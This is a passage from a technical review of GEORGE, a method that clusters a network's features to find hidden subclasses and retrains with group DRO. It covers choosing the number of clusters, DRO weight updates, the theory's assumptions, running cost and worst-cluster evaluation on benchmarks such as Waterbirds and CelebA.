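| BIC, corrected | 3 | 3 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap statistic | 3 | 3 | 30 | 21 | 1 |

Choosing k by the silhouette score recovered 21 of the 25 groups because touching groups stayed merged. This is a serious weakness for GEORGE, since a rare subclass often touches a common one. Choosing k by the variance ratio, which compares the variance between clusters with the variance within them and adjusts for k, recovered all 25. Schubert recommends the variance ratio, BIC or the gap statistic, but also argues that no single k is optimal, because a dataset can have meaningful structure at several levels.

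BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, balances how well a model fits against how many parameters it has. For a Gaussian mixture, one chooses the k that minimizes

BIC = −2 log L + m log n

where L is the likelihood of the data, m the number of parameters and n the number of examples. In two dimensions each extra Gaussian adds six parameters: two for its mean, three for its covariance and one for its share of the data. The upper class of U-MNIST has 19,093 training images, so an extra cluster is worthwhile if it raises log L by at least 30. For a cluster of the 234 8s, this is a gain of only 0.13 per image. BIC is therefore unlikely to miss a rare subclass that forms a distinct group. But extra clusters also raise the likelihood when they merely approximate a curved or uneven shape, and UMAP maps are full of such shapes. On these maps BIC would probably choose too many clusters rather than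 too few.

BIC suits GEORGE in other ways, because GEORGE already fits Gaussian mixtures and BIC is defined for k = 1. But it could not be used to choose between BiT's features and the task network's, because likelihoods are not comparable either when the feature spaces differ in scale or number of dimensions.

The gap statistic compares the k-means objective on the real data with its value on random data that have no clusters. If SSE is the total squared distance from the points to their centres, then

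Gap(k) = average of log SSE(k) on random data − log SSE(k) on the real data

The usual rule for the gap statistic picks the smallest k whose gap is at least the gap at k + 1 minus an allowance for random variation. It can return k = 1, and did so for the single Gaussian cloud, but it failed on evenly spread points and gave unstable answers on the harder datasets. Because it relies on k-means, it also tends to split a large group instead of separating a small one.

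Density-based methods such as DBSCAN don't require k, and Schubert suggests them for clusters with irregular shapes, but they require a radius instead. *Debiasify* (2024), which also groups examples within each class, controls the number of clusters through a threshold. The developer still has to choose the radius or threshold, which determines how finely each class is divided.

The most direct solution is a small validation set with subclass labels. Sohoni and colleagues suggest using one to measure how well each clustering matches the true subclasses, or to compare the worst-subclass accuracy of the final models. This would have revealed the advantage of BiT on CelebA. But the set can't be very small if the subclass is rare. To get about 20 examples of a subclass from a random sample, a developer would have to label about 400 waterbirds, or about 1,600 digits from the upper class of U-MNIST.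 The developer must also know which subclasses to label, so the approach works only for weaknesses that someone already suspects.

### Sensitivity to k in later methods

Later methods that cluster features have mostly used a fixed k and then checked whether the choice affected the results. *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes* (Seo, Lee and Han, 2021) clusters each class with k-means and uses k = 8 in all its experiments. It also reports a test on CelebA that varied k for several target attributes. Average accuracy over the true subclasses levelled off at about four clusters and stayed stable over a wide range above that, though this average can hide a change in the worst subclass.

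The training method of Seo and colleagues may also be less sensitive to k than group DRO. It weights each example by the average loss of its cluster divided by the cluster's size, so each cluster's total weight is proportional to its average loss. A small fragment that has a high loss by chance gets too much weight, but the other clusters still contribute to the training loss. Group DRO minimizes only the loss of the worst cluster, so such a fragment can do more harm. This could explain why their results stayed stable as k grew while GEORGE's accuracy on U-MNIST fell, although the two tests used different data and the U-MNIST test used up to 100 clusters.

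*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) clusters the whole training set at once and uses the clusters to decide which examples a network should represent more similarly and which less similarly. On CelebA, worst-subclass accuracy was unstable and mostly low with fewer than eight clusters, but stable with eight or more. Eight clusters over two classes is an average of four per class, close to where Seo and colleagues' results levelled off. CelebA has only two labelled subclasses per class for this task, so both methods needed more clusters than subclasses. Faces also differ in ways such as age and pose, and with only two clusters k-means may split a class by one of these instead of by sex.

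Le and colleagues also measured purity, the share of examples that match the most common attribute in their cluster. For spurious attributes such as sex, purity was 96.5% with 4 clusters, 97.3% with 8 and 97.8% with 16. But purity tends to rise with k whether or not the clusters are meaningful. Blond men are also less than 1% of CelebA, so purity could exceed 97% even if every blond man were in a cluster of women.

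*Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers* (2024) varied the number of subgroups from 2 to 10 on CIFAR-100 and also reported stable results. However, it looks for directions in the feature space instead of clusters, and the test measured how closely the best directions matched the true subgroups, not the accuracy of a retrained model.

Choosing the number of groups is only part of the problem, because the same k can divide a class in helpful or harmful ways. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared different groupings on four datasets and found that some gave worse results than ordinary training (ERM), with similar patterns across the datasets. It recommends keeping ordinary training when nobody knows whether the available groups are related to the bias. A developer who chooses k by silhouette score is in much the same position, because the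 score doesn't show whether the clusters are related to the bias.

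## Training with group DRO on the clusters

Once every training example has a cluster number, GEORGE trains a second network with the same architecture as the first. Only the training objective uses the cluster numbers, so the trained network can make predictions from the image alone.

### The objective and the updates

Write Lₖ(θ) for the average loss of a network with parameters θ on the training examples in cluster k. Group DRO looks for the parameters that make the largest of these averages as small as possible:

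min over θ of max over k of Lₖ(θ)

If the clusters matched the true subclasses exactly, this would be the worst-subclass loss on the training data.

Training only on the worst cluster is awkward, because a different cluster may be the worst at the next step. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. They instead give each cluster a weight qₖ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and rewrite the objective as

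min over θ of max over q of Σₖ qₖ Lₖ(θ)

The two objectives are equal, because the weighted sum is largest when the worst cluster has all the weight. The advantage of the second form is that the weights can change gradually. Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a cluster k uniformly at random, pick a training example from it, and compute the loss ℓ on that example.
2. Multiply qₖ by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
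3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the network's parameters by −η_θ qₖ ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and η_θ is a second step size.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples, which gives loss estimates for several clusters at once. The table shows two updates with four clusters, assuming that every batch covers all four. The step size η_q is 1, larger than usual, to make the changes easy to see.

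| Cluster | Starting weight | First loss | Weight after first update | Second loss | Weight after second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.68 |

In the first update, the algorithm multiplies the four weights by e^0.1, e^0.2, e^0.4 and e^1.5, or 1.11, 1.22, 1.49 and 4.48. It then divides each weight by their sum, which gives cluster D a weight of 0.54. The network takes a gradient descent step using 0.13∇L_A + 0.15∇L_B + 0.18∇L_C + 0.54∇L_D. In this example, the step lowers the loss on D to 0.9 and slightly raises the losses on A and B.

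The weight of D rises again in the second update, although its loss has fallen. A cluster's weight is proportional to the exponential of η_q times the sum of its losses so far, so a cluster gains weight as long as its loss stays well above the others. The weights stop changing when all the losses are equal.

A simpler method is to fix the weights in advance, for example by sampling every group equally often. When Sagawa and colleagues tried this with the true groups, worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, fixed weights gave 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Equal sampling doesn't account for some groups being harder to fit than others. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the group DRO solution, but finding it requires solving the group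 DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, these weights may not exist.

Sohoni and colleagues changed the objective for the skin lesion data, which they evaluate by AUC. Malignant images are scarce in this dataset, and ERM classifies every benign image correctly but does much worse on the malignant ones. Plain group DRO would therefore focus on the malignant class and ignore differences between benign clusters. For each benign cluster, they instead average the loss over that cluster and all the malignant images together, and minimize the largest of these averages.

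Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex. After T steps with m groups, the expected gap between the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters and the best possible value is at most

2m √(10 (B_θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T)

where B_θ, B_∇ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The bound falls as 1/√T but grows slightly faster than m, so doubling the number of clusters requires more than four times as many steps for the same guarantee. This may be one more reason to avoid splitting classes into many small clusters, though an upper bound need not reflect how training actually behaves.

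Neural networks have non-convex losses, and theory for this case is still at an early stage. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for learning a single neuron with squared loss. The learned neuron's loss is within a constant factor of the best neuron's under the worst weighting of the groups, even when some labels are arbitrarily wrong. The algorithm assumes the groups are known.

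### Why large networks need strong regularization

A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones. All the cluster losses, and therefore their maximum, are then close to zero, so the network is nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Changing the cluster weights has almost no effect because the gradients are also close to zero. The network may still fail on new images from a rare subclass if it has memorized the few training examples of that subclass.

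Sagawa and colleagues compared the two objectives with the usual settings, with much stronger weight decay, and after a single epoch of training. These are worst-subclass accuracies on test images, with group DRO using the true subclasses:

| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | One epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% |
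| CelebA | Usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | Strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| | One epoch | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Sagawa and colleagues say that the two objectives perform similarly under the usual settings. This is true of CelebA, but on Waterbirds group DRO was already 17 points ahead.

Regularization lowered ERM's accuracy on the rare subclass and raised group DRO's. A strongly regularized network cannot fit every training image, and the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, ERM's training accuracy on the worst subclass was only 35.7%, while group DRO's was 97.5%. Regularization also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carries over to new images.

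The best form of regularization depends on the network. For the language model BERT on MultiNLI, early stopping helped but stronger weight decay did not. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) added random noise to the gradients instead of using weight decay, and found similar or slightly better worst-group accuracy on five datasets.

The choice of regularization strength is a weak point in the claim that GEORGE needs no subclass labels. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues copied their group DRO settings from Sagawa and colleagues, who had tuned them using worst-group accuracy on validation data with true group labels. GEORGE's results on these two datasets therefore benefit indirectly from those labels. On U-MNIST and the skin lesions, Sohoni and colleagues ran their own search and found that the settings made little difference. A developer with a new dataset and a large network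 would have no settings tuned on a labelled benchmark to copy.

Even with subclass labels, tuning is difficult when the rare subclass is very small. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and other methods on datasets with 800 training and 200 validation images. The smallest groups had eight training and two validation images, so validation accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They conclude that having so few minority examples makes tuning unreliable.

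Regularization also cannot make an inherently hard subclass easier to classify. On the skin lesion dataset, group DRO with true subclass labels did not substantially reduce even the training loss on benign images without a patch. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that the network may lack the capacity to do better.

### The size adjustment

Groups with equal training losses can have unequal test losses, because the gap between training and test performance is usually wider for small groups. In the Waterbirds network with strong weight decay, group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest subclass and by 1.0 point on the largest.

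Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term that depends on nₖ, the number of training examples in group k:

min over θ of max over k of [Lₖ(θ) + C/√nₖ]

The constant C controls the strength of the adjustment. With C = 2, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjusted losses of these two groups are equal when the training loss on the waterbirds is about 0.23 lower. The term does not depend on θ, so it leaves each group's gradient unchanged, but it raises the weights of small groups in the second part of each step. In ERM the same term would only add a constant to the loss.

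On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-subclass accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-subclass accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, because the gap between training and test varied less across groups. Setting C too high can harm the large subclasses. At C = 4 on Waterbirds, the small subclasses did better and the large ones did worse.

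The adjustment is larger for smaller clusters, even if they aren't real subclasses. With C = 2, it would add 0.63 to the loss of a cluster of ten outliers, more than twice what it would add for the waterbirds on land if they formed their own group. This is another reason for GEORGE's minimum cluster size. GEORGE uses C = 2 on Waterbirds, 3 on CelebA, 1 on the skin lesions and 0 on U-MNIST.

### Why impure clusters can still help

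Going by the recall and precision reported earlier, the GEORGE cluster that best matches waterbirds on land holds about 268 images: 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land and 217 waterbirds on water. Under ERM, those 51 images carry about 1% of the total weight in the loss. If group DRO puts all its weight on their cluster, their share rises to 19%. Group DRO cannot keep all its weight there for long, because a network trained only on waterbirds would learn to classify every bird as a waterbird, and the loss on the landbird clusters would rise.

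A more realistic case divides the weight equally between this cluster and the one that best matches landbirds on water. On the same basis, the second cluster holds about 171 landbirds on water and 348 on land. The weights on the four subclasses are then:

| Subclass | Share of weight, ERM | Share of weight, two impure clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 40.5% |
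| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 33.5% |

A network that used only the background would classify 95% of the examples correctly under ERM's weighting, but only 74% under group DRO's weighting here. Group DRO therefore penalizes reliance on the background much more, even though most of the images in both clusters come from common subclasses. Those common images are also unlikely to be typical. GEORGE clusters Waterbirds by the loss component, so they are mostly images on which the first network had a high loss.

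Sagawa and colleagues also tested group DRO with imperfect groups. On CelebA, they replaced the attribute for sex with one for wearing lipstick, and added four attributes with no special connection to the problem (glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). Together with hair colour, these gave 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original subclasses, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM with the same strong weight decay. Some of the 64 groups probably still contained a high proportion of blond men, because lipstick separates most blond women from most blond men.

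### What impurity costs

An impure cluster can hide a high loss on the rare subclass. Suppose the 51 waterbirds on land have an average loss of 2.0 and the 217 on water have an average loss of 0.1. The average for the cluster is 0.19 × 2.0 + 0.81 × 0.1, or about 0.46. Group DRO would then give more weight to a landbird cluster with a loss of 0.5 on every image, although the average loss on the waterbirds on land is four times as high. With true subclass labels, group DRO would compute the loss on the waterbirds on land separately and shift weight to them.

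More generally, because losses are never negative, the average loss on the rare examples inside a cluster is at most the cluster's average loss divided by its precision. At a precision of 0.19, that limit is 5.3 times the cluster's loss. This is still a much tighter limit than ERM gives, since the average loss on the 56 rare birds in Waterbirds can be up to 86 times the average over the whole dataset. For blond men on CelebA, the factor is 7.1 with GEORGE's usual clusters and 1.1 with those from BiT, the pretrained network. This fits the much higher accuracy that the BiT clusters gave.

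The limit does not cover rare examples outside the cluster. The other five waterbirds on land are in a cluster with about 845 waterbirds and have almost no influence on its average. This probably matters little on Waterbirds, because the first network presumably classified those five fairly well, but it could matter where recall is lower.

A developer cannot calculate the limit either, because precision is unknown without subclass labels. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) makes a similar objection to GEORGE, that a single set of guessed groups gives an objective with no fixed relation to the true one. Its method minimizes the loss under the worst group assignment in a set of plausible ones. This loss is an upper bound on the true objective if the set contains the true assignment. The developer then has to define a set large enough to contain the true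 assignment but small enough to be useful.

Impurity also weakens the size adjustment. With C = 2, the 56 waterbirds on land would receive an extra 0.27 as their own group, but a cluster of 268 images that includes 51 of them receives only 0.12. The adjustment is smaller because larger groups are usually harder to overfit, even though the network can memorize those 51 birds just as easily.

A cluster can keep a high loss because some of its examples are impossible to fit. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) demonstrates this with three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, where 20% of the labels in the first group were wrong. The loss on that group stayed the highest, so group DRO trained only on it and not on the minority group. A cluster that mixes a rare subclass with mislabelled images could receive high weight for the same reason.

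### Reweighting examples instead of assigning them

Sohoni and colleagues also provide a theory of when the method should work. It avoids assigning each example to a single subclass, because even perfect knowledge of the data would not settle every case when subclasses overlap. It gives each example a weight for every subclass c of its class instead:

w(x, c) = p(x | subclass c) / p(x | class)

Here p is the probability density of the features x. By Bayes' rule, the weight equals the probability that the example belongs to subclass c, divided by the subclass's share of the class. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of their class, so an image that certainly shows one has a weight of 20, an image that gives no evidence either way has a weight of 1, and an image that certainly shows a waterbird on water has a weight of 0.

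**Lemma 1** says that these weights recover the loss on a subclass without labels. Let R_c be the average loss on the training examples of subclass c, and let R̃_c be the average of w(x, c) times the loss over all the examples in the class. The two have the same expected value, because the class density cancels:

∫ [p(x | c) / p(x | class)] ℓ(x) p(x | class) dx = ∫ p(x | c) ℓ(x) dx

The weights are at most 1/π_min, where π_min is the share of the smallest subclass in the data. If the loss is also bounded, a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities shows that the difference between R̃_c and R_c shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. In a simulation by Sohoni and colleagues with Gaussian subclasses in three dimensions, the difference shrank as n^(−0.5065), close to the predicted exponent of −0.5.

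Suppose a rare subclass makes up 10% of its class, and the images in the class come in two forms, A and B. Form A accounts for 80% of the rare subclass and 20% of the rest of the class, so it makes up 26% of the class overall. The network's loss is 2 on form A and 0.1 on form B.

- The true loss on the rare subclass is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.62.
- The weights for the rare subclass are 0.8/0.26 = 3.08 for form A and 0.2/0.74 = 0.27 for form B.
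- The weighted average over the whole class is 0.26 × 3.08 × 2 + 0.74 × 0.27 × 0.1 = 1.62.

The result is exact, although nobody can tell for certain which subclass any single image belongs to.

### From clustering error to loss error

In practice the densities are unknown, and clustering only estimates them. **Lemma 2** limits the damage from errors in these estimates. It measures error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the estimated distribution of every class and every subclass is within ε of the true one, and the loss never exceeds M. Write R̂_c for the weighted average loss with estimated weights. With high probability,

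|R̂_c − R̃_c| ≤ 3Mε/π̂_min + O(1/√n)

where π̂_min is the estimated share of the smallest subclass.

The proof splits the error in the weight w into two parts. Error in the subclass density contributes at most 2ε. Error in the class density is magnified when that density is small, because the weight divides by it. But an estimated weight is at most 1 divided by the subclass's estimated share of its class, so this part contributes at most 2ε/π̂_min. Since π̂_min is at most one half, the total is at most 3ε/π̂_min. Multiplying this by M bounds the resulting error in the loss.

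The clustering has to be more accurate when the smallest subclass is rarer. On Waterbirds π_min is 1.2%, so the factor 3/π_min is about 257. If each misclassified image counts as a loss of 1, so that M = 1, ε must be below 0.0004 to keep this part of the error below 0.1. For waterbirds on land, the proof supports a smaller factor of about 42, because it needs only their share of the waterbird class, which is 5%. This requires ε to be below 0.0024, which is still very hard to achieve with a density estimated from 1,113 images.

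**Theorem 1** combines these results. It assumes that each subclass is a different Gaussian in the feature space and that the loss and the classifier change smoothly, with bounded parameters. It estimates the Gaussians with a particular algorithm that has a proven error limit. Let f̂ be the classifier that minimizes the largest R̂_c. With high probability,

R_worst(f̂) − min over f of R_worst(f) ≤ Õ(1/√n)

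where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. In general, no method can guarantee a faster rate even with the true subclass labels, so in this sense the missing labels cost nothing. ERM has no such guarantee, as the earlier example with four Gaussian clouds shows.

The proof has five steps:

1. For each class, the algorithm estimates the whole mixture of Gaussians to within an error ε of order 1/√n.
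2. If two mixtures are close enough, their individual Gaussians can be matched so that each pair is close too. The error grows by a factor that depends only on the true mixture.
3. Lemma 2 turns this into an error of order 1/√n in the weighted loss for each subclass, and Lemma 1 connects the weighted loss to the true one.
4. A standard result from learning theory extends the limit from one fixed classifier to all the classifiers under consideration at once.
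5. If the estimated worst-subclass loss is within δ of the true one for every classifier, then minimizing the estimate gives a classifier whose true worst-subclass loss is within 2δ of the best.

The main difficulty is the factor in the second step, which can be enormous when two subclasses overlap heavily, because very different pairs of Gaussians can then produce almost the same mixture. The theorem treats this factor as a constant because it does not depend on n.

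### How the theory compares with practice

Theorem 1 is asymptotic and gives no useful guarantee for datasets of this size. The algorithm in the first step needs roughly kd²/ε² examples for k Gaussians in d dimensions. For two Gaussians in one dimension and 1,113 waterbirds, ε is about 0.04, ignoring constants and logarithms. Multiplying by the smaller factor of 42 gives an error bound of about 1.8 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The fourth step has a similar problem, because its error grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and a ResNet-50 has millions.

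The assumption that subclasses are Gaussian is also doubtful. In 60% of runs on U-MNIST, GEORGE split the digit 7 into two clusters by writing style, one mostly of 7s with a bar across the stem. On the skin lesions, the benign images without a patch split into those that had needed a biopsy and those that had not. A subclass named by people can therefore form several groups in feature space. In principle this is harmless, because the loss on a subclass is an average of the losses on its parts and cannot exceed the largest of these, but with limited data each extra part makes the loss estimates noisier.

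The theorem requires the true number of subclasses, which GEORGE has to estimate with the silhouette score. It also requires the feature space in which the subclasses are Gaussian. GEORGE substitutes the first network's features, usually after applying UMAP or keeping only the loss component, and neither step is likely to preserve Gaussian shapes. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that a small total variation error is hard to ensure in practice.

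The proof also assumes that the examples used to estimate the Gaussians are independent of those used to compute the loss. Splitting the data in half would meet this condition, but the experiments used all the data for both steps. This was sensible, because halving Waterbirds would have left about 28 waterbirds on land for each step.

The largest difference is that the theory uses soft assignments and the experiments used hard ones. Sohoni and colleagues give a version of the group DRO algorithm for soft assignments. It picks a subclass c at random and draws an example from the whole class that contains c. It multiplies the subclass's weight by exp(η_q w(x, c) ℓ) and the gradient by w(x, c), so one example can contribute to the loss of several subclasses. Sohoni and colleagues used hard assignments throughout their experiments because these worked better in preliminary ones, but they give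 no figures for the comparison.

Theorem 1 does not cover hard assignments. In the example with forms A and B, an image of form A has a 31% chance of belonging to the rare subclass, and an image of form B has a 3% chance. Assigning every image to its most probable subclass would therefore leave the rare subclass empty, however many images there were, while the soft weights recover that subclass's loss exactly.

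Soft weights may still do worse on real data because they depend more heavily on the estimated densities. If the clusters are not Gaussian, the estimated probabilities can be badly wrong even when most examples fall in the right cluster. The weights can also reach 20 for a subclass that makes up 5% of its class, so a few images can dominate a batch.

Outside information could make the soft weights more reliable. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) also reweights examples by soft group assignments, but it uses a small dataset with both true and noisy group labels to estimate how often each true group receives each noisy label. GEORGE has no such dataset, so it cannot check its probabilities this way.

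The theory therefore explains why group DRO on clusters can work and why rare subclasses require accurate clustering. It doesn't explain the gains on Waterbirds, where the clusters are far less accurate than Lemma 2 requires. The change in the weights of the four subclasses better explains those gains.

### Running cost

GEORGE takes two to three times as long as ordinary training, because it trains two networks. Group DRO itself adds little. Sagawa and colleagues found that it took less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of epochs. Sohoni and colleagues report these average times in minutes:

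| Dataset | First network (ERM) | Clustering | Second network (group DRO) | Total relative to ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST | 9 | 6 | 10 | 2.8 |
| ISIC | 31 | 2 | 32 | 2.1 |
| Waterbirds | 90 | 1 | 91 | 2.0 |
| CelebA | 177 | 17 | 179 | 2.1 |

The CelebA runs used four GPUs and the others used one. Clustering takes from 1 to 17 minutes, and its running time grows faster than the number of examples. For larger datasets, Sohoni and colleagues suggest clustering a random subset, which they say usually does little harm to the clusters. However, a random tenth of Waterbirds would contain only five or six waterbirds on land.

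Training the second network for fewer epochs saves more time. On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE kept over 70% of its improvement in worst-subclass accuracy when the whole procedure took 1.3 times as long as ERM. The same was true on U-MNIST after Sohoni and colleagues fixed k at 5 and adjusted the learning rate schedule.

These times exclude the search for good settings. On the skin lesions, Sohoni and colleagues tried three values each of weight decay, learning rate and C for the second network. Training all 27 combinations once, at 32 minutes each, would take more than 14 hours.

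## Using clusters to measure failures and select a model

A developer can use the clusters from the first stage of GEORGE without running the second. Without subclass labels, the developer can't measure a model's accuracy on each subclass but can measure it on each cluster. A cluster with unusually low accuracy may reveal a subclass on which the model fails. GEORGE also uses accuracy on the clusters to decide which version of its second network to keep.

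### Worst-cluster accuracy as an estimate

GEORGE fits its clusters on the training images and then assigns each validation image to one of them. The first network computes the image's features, and GEORGE reduces them as it did in training, with UMAP or the loss component. The Gaussian mixture for the image's class then picks the most probable cluster. This step requires the class label, since a waterbird can only join a waterbird cluster, but not the subclass label. If V_k is the set of validation images in cluster k, worst-cluster accuracy is

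min over k of (images in V_k that the model classifies correctly) / (images in V_k)

where k runs over the clusters of every class. The assignments don't depend on the model under test, so a developer can compare several models on the same groups.

Sohoni and colleagues compared this figure with the true worst-subclass accuracy of ordinary ERM models:

| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Worst-cluster accuracy | True worst-subclass accuracy |
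|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| U-MNIST | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

On all three datasets, accuracy on the worst cluster is far enough below the average for a developer to notice that something is wrong. But it is higher than the true accuracy on the worst subclass by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and 16.4 points on CelebA, the two datasets where the failure is most serious.

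The clusters on these two datasets are impure, which is why worst-cluster accuracy overestimates accuracy on the worst subclass. Only about 19% of the relevant Waterbirds cluster is waterbirds on land. Accuracy is 63.3% on these birds and 76.8% on the cluster, which implies about 80% on the rest of the cluster, if the 19% share also holds for new images and this is the worst cluster. The same calculation for CelebA, where 14% of the cluster is blond men, gives about 59% for the blond women in it. Both figures are low for common subclasses, as expected when clusters are based on the loss component. Worst-cluster accuracy therefore depends partly on where the mixture draws the boundary between clusters. Moving the boundary towards the misclassified side would lower this accuracy, even with the same model and subclasses.

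Purer clusters give a better estimate of worst-subclass accuracy. On CelebA, the ERM model's worst-cluster accuracy was 33.9% with clusters from the pretrained network BiT. That is 6.4 points below the true worst-subclass accuracy, while the estimate from less pure clusters was 16.4 points too high.

On U-MNIST the estimate is too low by the benchmark's definition because GEORGE often found a small cluster of crossed 7s, on which accuracy was below 90%. The benchmark counts all 7s as one subclass, so its figure averages the crossed 7s with the easier plain ones. The lower number would be more useful to a bank that reads cheques from countries where people cross their 7s.

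Sohoni and colleagues also suggest using the clusters to estimate how much retraining has helped. This worked on CelebA, where GEORGE raised worst-cluster accuracy by 14.1 points and true worst-subclass accuracy by 13.4. On Waterbirds, worst-cluster accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, while true worst-subclass accuracy rose by 12.9. A developer who relied on the clusters there would have concluded that training the second network had hardly helped.

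### The biopsy cluster in the skin lesion data

The best argument for measuring performance on clusters comes from ISIC, the skin lesion dataset. In 70% of runs, the benign images without a coloured patch split into further clusters. In one of these clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with under 7% in every other cluster.

The archive records how doctors confirmed each diagnosis, for example by expert agreement on a single image or by later images that showed no change. The researchers used these records to define the biopsy cases as a subclass only after noticing them in the clusters. The ERM model's AUC was 0.957 over all benign lesions, 0.922 on those without a patch and 0.875 on those that needed a biopsy. Its worst-cluster AUC was 0.893, closer to the biopsy figure than to the patch-free one. A developer who had labelled only the patches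 would have missed the larger drop in AUC on biopsied lesions.

This affects how a clinic should choose the model score above which it treats a lesion as suspicious. Clinics usually choose this threshold from the ROC curve, which plots the share of cancers detected against the share of benign lesions that cause a false alarm, for every possible threshold. Suppose half of the benign images have a patch and the model never mistakes one of these for cancer. A threshold that causes false alarms on 10% of all benign images then causes them on 20% of those without a patch, and probably on a higher share of the benign lesions that need a biopsy. Ordinary patients don't have these patches, so the clinic would get about twice as many false alarms as it had planned for. If it raised the threshold to reduce them, it would miss more cancers.

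Sohoni and colleagues instead warn that with a single threshold taken from the overall curve, sensitivity on the biopsy subclass would be substantially lower than intended. Sensitivity is the share of cancers detected, but they define the subclass to contain only benign lesions, so the term doesn't strictly apply. Their warning would hold if cancers that resemble these lesions also received low scores. This is plausible, because doctors found the lesions hard to judge too, but the AUC figures don't show it.

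Group DRO did not noticeably improve performance on the biopsy cases, even though GEORGE had found them. On this dataset, clustering helped only with measurement.

### Choosing which version of a network to keep

A network's accuracy on each subclass changes during training, so developers save several versions and keep the one with the best validation result. Sohoni and colleagues tried different criteria for this choice without changing the training. The table shows worst-subclass accuracy on the test images.

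| Training | Criterion on validation data | Waterbirds | U-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Average accuracy, reweighted | 63.3% | 93.9% |
| | Average accuracy, unweighted | 60.7% | 94.2% |
| | True worst-subclass accuracy | 68.8% | 94.5% |
| GEORGE | Worst-cluster accuracy, reweighted | 76.2% | 95.7% |
| | Worst-cluster accuracy, unweighted | 83.3% | 95.7% |
| | True worst-subclass accuracy | 83.8% | 96.3% |

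By default, Sohoni and colleagues reweight the evenly split Waterbirds validation set to match the training proportions. Computing these weights requires subclass labels, but they do this to imitate the validation set that a developer without such labels would normally have. The unweighted criterion counts every image equally.

Removing the weights raises GEORGE's accuracy on Waterbirds by 7.1 points, almost as much as using the true subclass labels. This is because of how the subclasses are split between clusters. Going by the training figures, the relevant cluster captures about 91% of waterbirds on land and 21% of waterbirds on water. When the two subclasses are equally common, waterbirds on land make up 0.91/(0.91 + 0.21), or about 81%, of the cluster instead of 19%, so accuracy on the cluster is almost a direct measure of accuracy on this rare subclass.

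The paper's headline claim, an improvement of "up to 22 percentage points", also comes from this comparison. It is the difference between 83.3% for GEORGE and 60.7% for ERM when both are selected on the unweighted validation set. Sohoni and colleagues report the same two figures in their blog post. With the default weights, the gain is 12.9 points. Changing the selection criterion adds the other 9.7 points by raising GEORGE's result by 7.1 and lowering ERM's by 2.6. If both models are selected by true worst-subclass accuracy, the gain is 15.0 points.

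The 22 points therefore depend on a validation set that is much richer in rare subclasses than the training set. Sohoni and colleagues argue that such differences are realistic in many situations, and a hospital might indeed validate a model on a different mix of patients. But a validation set drawn at random from the training data will have about the same proportions as the training set. The Waterbirds validation set is evenly split only because the benchmark's makers knew the backgrounds. For this reason, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) draws a new validation set from the training data instead of using the official one, so that knowledge of the failing groups can't leak into model selection.

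An optimistic estimate can still select a good model, because only the ranking of the saved versions matters. In a randomly chosen Waterbirds run, worst-cluster accuracy closely followed true worst-subclass accuracy throughout training, especially without the weights. Sohoni and colleagues report the same pattern elsewhere, except on CelebA with the standard clusters. Even there, selecting by true worst-subclass accuracy raised GEORGE's accuracy on blond men only from 53.7% to 54.9%, so most of the shortfall came from training on poor clusters.

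### Finding failing subgroups without retraining

A separate line of research, usually called slice discovery, looks for subgroups on which a trained model fails and leaves it to the model's developers to fix those failures. It generally uses validation data because, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out, deep networks often fit their training data nearly perfectly, leaving few errors to study.

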